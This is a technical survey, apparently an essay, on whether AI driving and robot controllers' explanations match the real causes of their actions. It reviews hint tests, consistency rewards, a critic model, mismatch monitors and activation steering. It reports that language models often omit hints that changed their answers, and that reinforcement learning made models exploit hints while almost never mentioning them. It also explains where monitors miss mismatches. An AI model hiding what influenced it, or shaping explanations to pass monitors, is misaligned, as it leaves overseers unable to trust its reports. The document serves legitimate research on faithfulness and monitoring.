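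The five paths nearly coincided for all four models whenever the camera images were available. When the researchers hid the images but kept the car's recent motion, OpenREAD's paths began to spread apart, and they spread further when the researchers hid the motion data too. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed together in every condition. Chembu and colleagues conclude that its planner uses the images and the recent motion but never the text.

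The KAIST study found that changing the meaning of the same model's text moved its path by roughly half a metre or more, beyond the effect of a paraphrase. In both studies, removing the text hardly changed Alpamayo-1.5's path as long as the model had its images and motion data. The studies disagree only about whether different words can change the path, and several differences between the tests may explain this.

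First, Manalu and colleagues averaged over 349 scenes, whereas the injection test used one. The images in that scene contradicted most of the inserted texts, so the model may have been right to ignore those texts.

The measurements also differed. Chembu and colleagues judged the paths by eye from plots, which could easily hide an effect of the size that the KAIST study measured. Suppose a text makes the car brake slightly harder throughout its 6.4-second plan, enough to move the path by 0.64 m on average. The extra deceleration is only about 0.09 m/s², and after three seconds the car is about 0.4 m behind where it would otherwise have been. Few people would notice that difference on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

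The researchers also used different text and inputs. Manalu and colleagues edited the model's own sentence and used recordings in the format Alpamayo was designed for. Chembu and colleagues wrote new reasons and used nuScenes images taken half a second apart. Text unlike a model's own may influence it less, but the evidence is mixed. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* tested both kinds of edit on one model. Changing only the direction words in the model's own text raised its path error by 0.05 m, less than replacing the text entirely did. But many of those texts had no words such as "left" or "right" to change, so the smaller edit was often incomplete.

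None of these differences explains why Alpamayo-1.5 ignored the text even without images or motion data, when text was its only remaining input. The inserted text may never have reached the planner. Alpamayo's action expert uses numbers that the backbone stored while processing the text, so replacing the words without recomputing those numbers would have no effect. It's also unclear which part of the model produced the path. The benchmark's standard prompts call for Alpamayo-1.5 to write its coordinates as text, but the discussion of the injection test refers to a separate "trajectory head". Testing an edit known to move the path would have shown whether the injection worked.

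The KAIST result is the better guide to how Alpamayo-1.5 usually behaves, since it covers many more scenes and measures the effect in metres. Simulator tests at Uber also support it: adding a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance the same model planned to travel. The claim that the text never affects the planner is therefore probably wrong. The injection test better supports the narrower claim that clear images can outweigh the text almost completely.

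### Influences that language models leave out

Erasing a truck tests whether a cause named in the text mattered. Researchers who study language models usually work in the other direction, introducing something that changes the model's answer and then checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

In a typical test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably caused the switch. Researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. For the invented car, they would darken the image in state A, watch the car start to brake, and check whether its sentence mentions the dark.

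The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The invented car's quirk could persist in the same way, because training that rewards only the action does not reward a model for reporting what influenced it.

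Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed the answer, how often the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models also acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people more often (53.9%) than hints that relied on consistency (35.5%).

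The length of the text people see may matter even more. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of what the reasoning contains. Either way, an operator who sees only a one-line summary of a long trace may miss an influence that the trace mentions.

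These percentages depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The difference between the two models' rates, 25% and 39%, is therefore less informative than the fact that both models often left out the hint.

Artificial hints could also make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. One sign of it is a model that contradicts itself, for example by answering "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the rivers' lengths, perhaps a habit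 of agreeing, probably determined the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

A driving version of this test would be fairly easy to run. An engineer could mirror the camera images, motion data and route instructions, then check whether "left" becomes "right" in both the text and the path. But this would work only in scenes where it doesn't matter which side of the road cars drive on, because traffic rules are not symmetrical.

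### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. They say any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out, so the hint test may detect incomplete explanations rather than false ones. This objection is especially relevant to driving, where a model may have time to generate only about 40 tokens.

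They support it partly by sampling the reasoning many times. If n attempts switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For hints that cited a professor, one small model, Gemma, reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

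This measure is generous, since a model that mentions the hint in 16 of 128 attempts scores 0.125 for a single attempt but 0.90 for sixteen. An operator reads only one explanation, which would leave out the hint seven times out of eight. The score hardly rose with more attempts when the hint was in the question's formatting or hidden in a pattern of black squares. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference between hints counts against the idea that models are occasionally faithful by luck. But the models almost never mentioned those hints in the first place, and a chance close to zero stays low even after 16 attempts.

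Their second argument is stronger. They separate a hint's effect on the answer into a part that passes through the reasoning and a part that bypasses it. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given the question x and the reasoning c. Let x′ be the question with the hint added, and c′ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

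The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model reads the reasoning that the hint led to, but not the hint. For the professor hints, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning was therefore influencing the answer, not just justifying one the model had already chosen.

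The same calculation applies to the two versions of the invented car, with the bright state A as x and the dark state I as x′. The first version brakes because of its sentence. If the image darkens but the sentence stays "the road is clear", the car does not brake, so the direct effect is 0. If the image stays bright but the sentence is replaced with "the car ahead is close", it brakes, so the indirect effect is 1. The second version brakes when the image is dark, regardless of the sentence, so its direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is 0.

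The first version does well by this measure, even though its explanation names the wrong cause. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation isn't proved unfaithful just because it omits a hint, and they don't claim that every explanation is faithful.

For an operator, it matters more whether the named cause was real. In the state with two causes, the gap is 15 m and the image is dark. "The car ahead is close" leaves out the darkness, but the short gap alone would have made the car brake. In state I, the same sentence leaves out the darkness and names something that made no difference. A hint-style test would fail the sentence in both states for not mentioning the darkness. Raising the brightness distinguishes the two cases, because the car keeps braking in the state with two causes, as the sentence implies, but stops braking in state I.

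## Training for consistent reasons and checking them during operation

If developers find that a controller's words don't match its actions, they can train the controller to make the two agree, or check each plan before the machine carries it out. Neither approach ensures that the text causes the action.

### What a faithful trace would have to do

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites part of the trace, which in their model runs from a scene description through a justification to a named decision such as "yield, keep lane". The trace must mediate the action, so that the observation affects the path only by way of the text. For any step k of the trace, this requires

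P(path | do(step k = new text), observation, earlier steps) = the average of P(path | decision) over the decisions that the new text leads to

The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a value by hand instead of letting the model produce it. If an engineer overwrites the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, whatever the image shows.

Suppose an engineer overwrites the hypothetical car's justification with "the road is clear". The car then writes "keep speed" 90% of the time and "brake" 10% of the time. If it acts only on its written decision, it will brake 10% of the time. If it brakes 60% of the time, the image must be affecting the car's path directly, not just through the text.

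Text carries information to the action in some controllers. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a robot a corrupted instruction but replaced its trace with the one it writes for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. Full mediation is much stricter, though. The models that Foutter and colleagues train all keep access to the image while planning, so full mediation is an ideal that their design doesn't enforce.

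### From causation to consistency

Checking the definition takes a separate intervention for each step of each trace, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a training objective. They therefore check something that is visible in an ordinary trace, namely whether its parts fit together. They compare five pairs:

1. the camera image and the scene description
2. the scene description and the justification
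3. the justification and the decision
4. the decision and the path
5. the justification and the path

Checking the last pair catches a path that fits the decision's label but not the reason given for the decision. A trace counts as consistent only if all five pairs pass.

The researchers' proof that every faithful trace is consistent relies on an extra assumption, that the words keep their ordinary meaning. A car that always turned left after writing "turn right" would satisfy the causal definition, because its text would completely control its path, but it would fail the fourth check. It is still reasonable to require that an explanation use words in their ordinary sense.

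Consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness, as the researchers say. One version of the invented car brakes in the dark whatever it writes. If the gap is 15 m and the image is dark, it might write that a car is close ahead, that the gap is too short and that it will brake, and then brake. All five pairs pass the consistency check, although replacing the text would not have changed the car's path.

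### Pinocchio, a critic for traces

To check pairs automatically, the team trained a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They collected 40,000 traces, split equally among four sources: annotations of human driving, a driving model's output, traces with one part swapped in from another scene, and traces to which a language model had added a subtle contradiction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the pairs in every trace as consistent or inconsistent.

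Four people labelled 100 of the traces to check Gemini's judgement. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of traces, depending on the pair. Agreement corrected for chance was lowest on the second pair. That pair is supposed to link the scene description to the justification, but Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. A justification could therefore pass even if it relied on something the description never mentioned, so the labels did not test the first link within the text.

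On 250 held-out examples, Pinocchio had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases. A critic that approved everything would score 0.5. Pinocchio did best at comparing justifications with decisions (0.94) and worst on the second pair (0.78).

The team then used the critic in reinforcement learning. For each scene, the driving model produces 16 answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward is

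−(path error in metres) + ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄ + ln p₅

where each p is the critic's probability that a pair is consistent. Five pairs at 0.9 cost the model only 0.53. If one of them falls to 0.01, the cost rises to 5.03, as much as five metres of path error, so the model can't make up for one glaring contradiction with four good pairs.

### What the reward changed

The team trained on American drives and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini judged the consistency of the results. All the models in the table started from the same supervised model.

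| Reward | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Image and scene | Decision and path | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Own text against swapped text | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| General-purpose judge | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
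| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points compared with the path-error reward, though path error was about 4% higher. It beat the general-purpose judge, which graded each answer against a reference trace and path, by only 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 on held-out American drives. The judge was better at keeping the scene description true to the image. Even with Pinocchio, nearly four in ten traces failed at least one check.

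The path-error reward does not depend on the text, yet it raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%. Most of the improvement was in the pairs that involve the path. Presumably the model planned more sensible paths, which matched its sensible-sounding text more often. Consistency can therefore rise substantially without any attempt to make the text influence the path.

The swapped-text reward is closest to the causal definition. It rewards the model for giving its path a higher probability after its own text than after text that calls for a different manoeuvre. It raised consistency barely more than the path-error reward did, but the consistency score doesn't measure how much the text influences the path. Replacing the trained models' text would test this influence, but Foutter and colleagues don't report doing so. It is therefore unknown whether Pinocchio or any of the other rewards increased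 it.

*Why2Speak* (2026) also tried to reward faithfulness. It rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning, but found no measurable gain in faithfulness over rewarding accuracy alone. One possible explanation it gives is that a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of some text, regardless of its content. Swapping in another complete trace prevents this, because text is present in both cases. The paper also found that results differed more between repeated training runs with the same reward than between rewards, so the 3.9-point gap between Pinocchio and the judge could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

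### The same model as teacher and examiner

This work used Gemini at almost every stage. Gemini wrote the reasons that the driving model first learned from, and was given the path the human driver took over the next six seconds to do so. It also inserted the contradictions, labelled the critic's training data and judged the final consistency.

If Gemini accepts "the car ahead is close" whenever a car is visible, Pinocchio learns to accept it too, the driving model is rewarded for writing it, and Gemini counts the result as an improvement. The human check only partly addresses this problem, because its 100 traces were produced before the reinforcement learning. That training reinforces text that the critic scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. People would need to label the finished model's output to find out how often this happened. The comparison with the general-purpose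 judge also favors Pinocchio, since only Pinocchio was trained on labels from the model that did the final scoring.

### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether their planner responds better to rare dangers. They took 66 German scenes and had Gemini add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's answers for the original and altered scenes. It scored the text, the path and how well the two matched from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a success.

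| Model | Text recognised the hazard | Path reacted to it | Text, path and hazard matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the general-purpose judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on path error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper presents the difference between 7.6% and 4.6% as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5. These percentages represent five scenes and three scenes, respectively (they imply that one of Alpamayo's 66 answers went unscored). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 70% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that training for consistency helps with rare hazards.

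The path results are somewhat stronger. The Pinocchio model's path reacted in 21 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 10. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the reward may not explain it, because the two models differ in many other ways. The model trained on path error is a fairer comparison. Its path reacted in 16 scenes, and the difference between 16 and 21 could easily be chance.

The same figures raise doubts about whether the text is faithful. The Pinocchio model's path reacted properly in 21 scenes, but its text correctly recognised the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the path responded to a danger that the text missed or described only vaguely. We would expect this if the image can affect the path without going through the text.

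### Alpamayo's consistency reward

NVIDIA used a simpler check when it trained a small version of Alpamayo-R1 by reinforcement learning. A program converted the planned path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the intended movements it identified in the model's text. The reward was 1 if they matched in both speed and direction, and 0 if they didn't or if the program could not interpret the text.

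A separate reward came from a large model that graded the text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time:

| Training | Path error | Grade for reasons | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With consistency reward added | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
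| With safety reward added | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made them look better but left them less consistent with the path. Rewarding a model for the explanations that sound best could have the same result. Adding the consistency reward reversed the decline in consistency and also reduced the path error.

A consistency reward can train a model to change its path to follow its text, or to change its text to describe the path it would have planned anyway. Both earn the same reward, but the text influences the path only in the first case. In the second, the model learns to predict its own path, so its explanations will match the path more closely and operators will find them harder to doubt.

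The reward for reasons could also teach the controller to stop giving a true explanation, just as imitating people's remarks can. If the reference explanation for state I mentions the car ahead, a grader would give "slowing for the car ahead" a high mark and "slowing because the image is dark" a low one, even if the darkness caused the braking. The consistency reward would not correct this, because both sentences match the braking.

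Results from other vision-language models support this caution. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reasoning generally became less faithful when reinforcement learning rewarded accuracy. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning was consistent with them helped keep answers and reasoning in agreement, but it favoured easy strategies, such as following a correct caption supplied with the image.

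### Choosing the action that fits the plan

A check during operation can do something that a reward can't guarantee, which is to give the text a say in what the machine does. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built such a check for a simulated robot arm that writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup", before each stage of a task. It works as follows:

1. The robot's model proposes ten possible action sequences for the current plan.
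2. A simulator predicts how each would end.
3. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, compares the predicted final image with the plan and answers whether the actions achieved it.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The method needs no retraining. On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. On new combinations of familiar skills, trying ten sequences instead of one raised success by up to 15 percentage points. When the background and camera angle changed, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points more than with the next-best method.

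Wu and colleagues say this improves faithfulness, by which they mean agreement between the plan and the outcome. Their method also makes the plan affect which actions the robot performs, even if the model that proposed those actions ignored the plan. If someone changed the plan to "pick up the butter", GPT-4o would reject the sequences that end with the soup in the gripper. The check covers only the goal, so it can't confirm a reason for picking up the soup first.

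The method also depends on at least one proposed sequence being good. Ten sequences will include a good one 97% of the time if each independently has a 30% chance of achieving the plan, but only about 10% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking cannot succeed when no proposal works, and that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object.

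The method would be difficult to use in a car. The experiments used copies of the simulator to predict outcomes exactly, whereas a real machine would need a learned model of its surroundings. The whole process took 347 milliseconds with ten proposals, several times longer than a car has between plans. The robot's text was also an unusually good standard for checking its actions, because its plans for familiar tasks were always correct and most failures came from the actions.

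### Monitoring a driving model

A driving model's text is a much less reliable standard. *Drive the Thoughts* examined 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5, recorded in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Before comparing each text with its path, annotators judged whether the text was true to the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. The text was reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

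In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable text, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Mismatched paths were more often unsafe: 7 of the 26 were, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

The researchers then tried to detect the mismatches automatically. Their simplest monitor reconstructs Alpamayo's rule-based reward. The others give the text and path to a judge, usually a language model, which rates how well they match from 1 to 5 and raises an alarm at 2 or below. The "lane-aware" monitors also give the judge the path's distance from the centre of the lane.

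That extra information solves the endpoint test's problem with bends in the road. In one example, the car's written explanation was that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 m to the right of its original heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, which matched the explanation.

| Monitor | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
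|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Path only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The rule-based monitor's poor result also casts doubt on the reward it imitates. Used as a reward, the monitor would have approved 17 of the 26 mismatched plans. However, it is a reconstruction and may differ from NVIDIA's program. It may also have missed so many mismatches because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-1.5 with a similar rule, which would have removed mainly the mismatches that the rule can detect. In either case, a high score on a rule used in training is poor evidence that the trained model's plans match their text.

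Speed is a problem for the more accurate monitors. Alpamayo makes a new plan about ten times a second. Of the judges the researchers timed, only Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of writing an answer, came close to that rate, and it raised false alarms on 30% of the matching plans. The best monitor's rate was 5%, which would still mean a false alarm about every two seconds if ordinary driving resembled the benchmark and errors on successive plans were independent. Neither assumption is likely to be true, but an alarm on a single plan is clearly too weak a reason for a drastic response.

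Waiting for a second alarm reduces false alarms but misses more mismatches. On 92 of the pairs, the Qwen monitor detected 22 of 25 mismatches with 16 false alarms. When it had to flag two plans in a row, it detected 15 mismatches with 2 false alarms. The wait would add only a tenth of a second of driving if the monitor could check plans as fast as they were produced.

All these figures apply only if people have already removed the unreliable text. In operation, a consistency monitor would not raise an alarm if a car generated text saying it would nudge left into the path of an oncoming vehicle, and then did so. It also would not raise one if the invented car braked in state I and generated text saying it was braking for the car ahead.

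### When a check fails

An alarm means that the text and path disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The text often describes something that isn't there, so the car shouldn't force its path to follow the text. It should first check the path by means that don't depend on the text, such as whether it stays on the road and clear of other road users. It should also make a new plan and compare that with its text. This adds little work, since the car already replans constantly.

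If the disagreement continues but the path appears safe, the car could slow gently and leave more room while it keeps checking. If the path fails the independent check, or the car can't find a plan that passes, it should switch to a separate fallback controller that can bring it to a stop somewhere safe. Braking hard in its lane at every alarm would create new dangers, especially from traffic behind. A robot arm at a table can usually just pause and ask for help, provided it isn't holding something it might drop or spill.

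How readily the car should use a fallback depends on how much harm a needless fallback does. The best monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* flagged 25 of the 100 plans, of which 7 were unsafe and 18 safe. Using the fallback at every alarm would be worthwhile only if the harm avoided on an unsafe plan were more than 18/7, or about 2.6, times the harm from a needless fallback. Unsafe plans are probably much rarer in ordinary driving than in this benchmark, which would raise the required ratio considerably.

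The paper suggests matching the response to the strength of the alarm. If the lane-aware monitors raise an alarm only at a score of 1, between 77% and 88% of alarms are correct, but the monitors catch only 27% to 42% of mismatches. That setting suits a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. Raising an alarm at 4 or below catches at least 88% of mismatches, but most alarms are false, so this setting suits only saving the plan for engineers to review. The researchers tested the monitors on recordings, and no alarm affected the driving, so it is still untested whether any of these responses would make a car safer.

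## Checking the words against the network's internal activity

Engineers can edit a car's text or erase an object from its images to see whether either affects its driving, but these tests cover only the changes they try. Suppose a car writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, and it no longer slows when an engineer erases the pedestrian from the images. The stated reason passes the test, but the network may respond to any upright shape near the kerb. It would then also slow for a signpost, and the engineer would discover this only by testing it with one.

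A network turns an image into an action by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Examining them can suggest causes of the action that nobody thought to test. An engineer can also change one internal quantity and leave the rest alone, which is hard to do with an image, since brightening it changes every pixel.

Suppose the hidden units of the invented car produce a signal g, which is the required deceleration, and a signal k, which is 1 if the image is darker than 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The car brakes if g + 5k − 3 is above zero, which gives the same behaviour as before. An engineer who found k would have a reason to try dark images, even if every test drive so far had been in daylight.

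### Reading a concept from the activations

A real network has no unit labelled "dark" or "pedestrian". To find out whether it represents a pedestrian ahead, an engineer can train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations:

1. Run the controller on many scenes and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Label each scene by whether there is a pedestrian ahead.
3. Fit weights u and a constant c so that p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·h + c)) is close to 1 for scenes with a pedestrian and close to 0 for the others.
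4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new scenes.

High probe accuracy means that the layer contains the information, but the controller may not use it. In state I, a probe could recover the required deceleration of 1 m/s² perfectly from g, even though the car brakes there because of k.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models that control robot arms: two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models whose training also included predicting future images. They took scenes that each model had learned to associate with one object and changed the instruction to name another object, also visible and within reach. The table shows which object the arm went for.

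| Model | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Yet probes on the two VLAs identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The models' behavior also depended somewhat on language. In the simulated tasks, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%.

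The probe result is less impressive than it sounds, because the probes read the activations at the words of the instruction, where the object's name was part of the input and so was easy to recover. A harder test is whether the information reaches the part of the model that plans the movement, which in π0.5 is the action expert. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could identify the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the language part of π0.5 and 62.6% from the action expert.

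They also found that information a probe could read often had no effect on behaviour. Probes could classify the prompt a model had received, for example as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Detecting "pedestrian ahead" with a probe inside a driving model would therefore be weak evidence that the car slowed for the pedestrian.

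### Changing the activity

To find out whether the controller uses a signal, an engineer has to change it while the controller runs. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h + a·u

strengthens the concept by an amount a, and

h′ = h − (u·h)u

removes it. The rest of the network then computes the action from h′. Adding to the activations in this way is called steering. As a control, the engineer repeats the test with a random direction and a change of the same size.

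In the invented car, the engineer can change g and k directly:

| State and change | g | k | g + 5k − 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, no change | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 | brake |
| I, dark signal removed | 1.0 | 0 | −2.0 | no braking |
| I, deceleration signal removed | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | brake |
| A, dark signal added | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 | brake |

These results, obtained without changing the image, contradict "the car ahead is close" as the reason for braking in state I.

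A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another instead of adding a chosen direction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to locate where they process changes in wording.

### Policy Dissection

Researchers steered controllers through their internal units before VLAs were common. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, borrowed the idea from experiments in which electrical stimulation of a monkey's motor cortex produced movements. Their method works on a controller that has already finished training:

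1. Run the controller for five episodes. Record the output of every hidden unit, along with physical quantities such as speed and turning rate.
2. Convert each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment.
3. For each physical quantity, pick the unit whose spectrogram is closest to it.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to find out whether a positive output from the unit should raise or lower the quantity.
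5. Fix the unit's output at a chosen value and watch the movement.

Step 4 computes 1 − 2|p|/π, where p is the average phase difference between the signals. The result is 1 if the signals rise and fall together and −1 if one rises as the other falls.

Step 3 always picks a unit, even if none is related to the quantity, so the match is only a guess until step 5 tests it. The tests went well. The team trained a simulated car in light traffic, then put it on roads with three times as many cars, as well as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Alone, it reached its destination in 75% of drives. When a person could press keys to activate its units, it succeeded in 95%, and the person acted in an average of only 2.55 time steps per drive. People who took over the steering and throttle instead acted in 30.58 steps and succeeded in 92% of drives. Much of the improvement came from the person's judgement,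 but that judgement could help only because the units did roughly what their labels described.

The method also made a two-legged robot crouch, jump and do a backflip in simulation, although the robot's training had only rewarded moving forward. For the backflip, the team activated units for height, pitch and knee force together.

These labels describe how the machine moves, but an operator also wants to know why. Even after identifying the unit that turns the car left, an engineer would have to trace what activated it to learn why the car turned. Li, Peng and colleagues also tested only controllers that read lists of measurements, not camera images.

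### Words inside vision-language-action models

VLAs have an advantage here, because they start out as models of language and retain some of its vocabulary internally. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this to put names to parts of the network. In each layer, one block produces a weighted sum

f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + …

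where the vectors w stay fixed and the input x determines the weights f. Each vector makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so one can list the words it favours most. In the language model on which π0 is based, for example, one vector favours "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The researchers counted a vector as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words had something in common, which is a lenient standard. By this standard, vectors had patterns about as often after robot training as before.

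The team then grouped vectors with related words, such as "slow" or "up", and held their weights constant while the robot worked. In simulation, "fast" groups moved the gripper 27.73% further than "slow" ones on average. On a real arm, "low" and "slow" had the expected effects, but with "high" and "fast" the arm behaved much as it did without intervention. The researchers suggest that the arm's normal movement may already count as high and fast. Neither randomly chosen vectors nor adding the word to the instruction had much effect.

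Only two of the four labels passed the test on the real arm. The evidence for "slow" is less direct than for "low", because in the speed test the arm carried out only the unaltered actions, and the team compared the movements the steered model would have made. They also found that a vector's meaning could change between models and tasks, so an engineer would have to repeat the check after retraining.

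Single units are often hard to label because a network represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of features, almost all of them zero at any moment, and is trained to rebuild the original activations from them. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. The paper treats steering as the test of whether the controller also uses a feature.

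Several groups have steered robots this way. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues used such features to change which object a real robot running π0.5 picked up when the instruction was empty, and that Jin and colleagues made two VLAs succeed less often by suppressing features linked to particular events in a task.

### What an intervention can get wrong

Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded the activations of a real robot arm's controller while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then inserted those activations when the arm was instructed to stack blocks. The arm moved toward the toy in 18 of 26 trials. In the reverse experiment, it carried out the recorded block task in all 26. Without inserted activations, the arm never did the task it hadn't been instructed to do, and with random activations of the same size, it did so once in 48 trials.

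They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials. The researchers conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The inserted activations replaced what appear to be the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the network has almost finished computing the movement. Inserting them is therefore close to playing back the recorded movement, and a playback would miss an object that had moved. Without the insertion, the same controller reached for the object in its new position. A change nearer the input is more informative because the network still has to compute the movement from the scene.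 In another experiment, the team gave the models no instruction and edited the activations where the instruction would have been. This restored the choice of goal in four of five models, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

Removing a signal can mislead in two further ways. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations tested, probably because other features carry the same information. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the controller ignores the concept. In other cases, removing a single feature made the robot fail. For most layers in the action parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. If removing the "pedestrian" signal makes a car drive erratically, this may show only that the removal broke the network. A good test checks for a specific predicted change,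 such as the car no longer slowing at the crossing but otherwise driving normally.

### Training a decoder to write sentences

A probe answers one question that an engineer chose in advance. A decoder is more flexible, because it is a language model that takes in another network's activations and answers questions about them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a general-purpose version, which works as follows:

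1. Run the target model on some text and record activations from one layer.
2. Write a question about them for which the correct answer is known.
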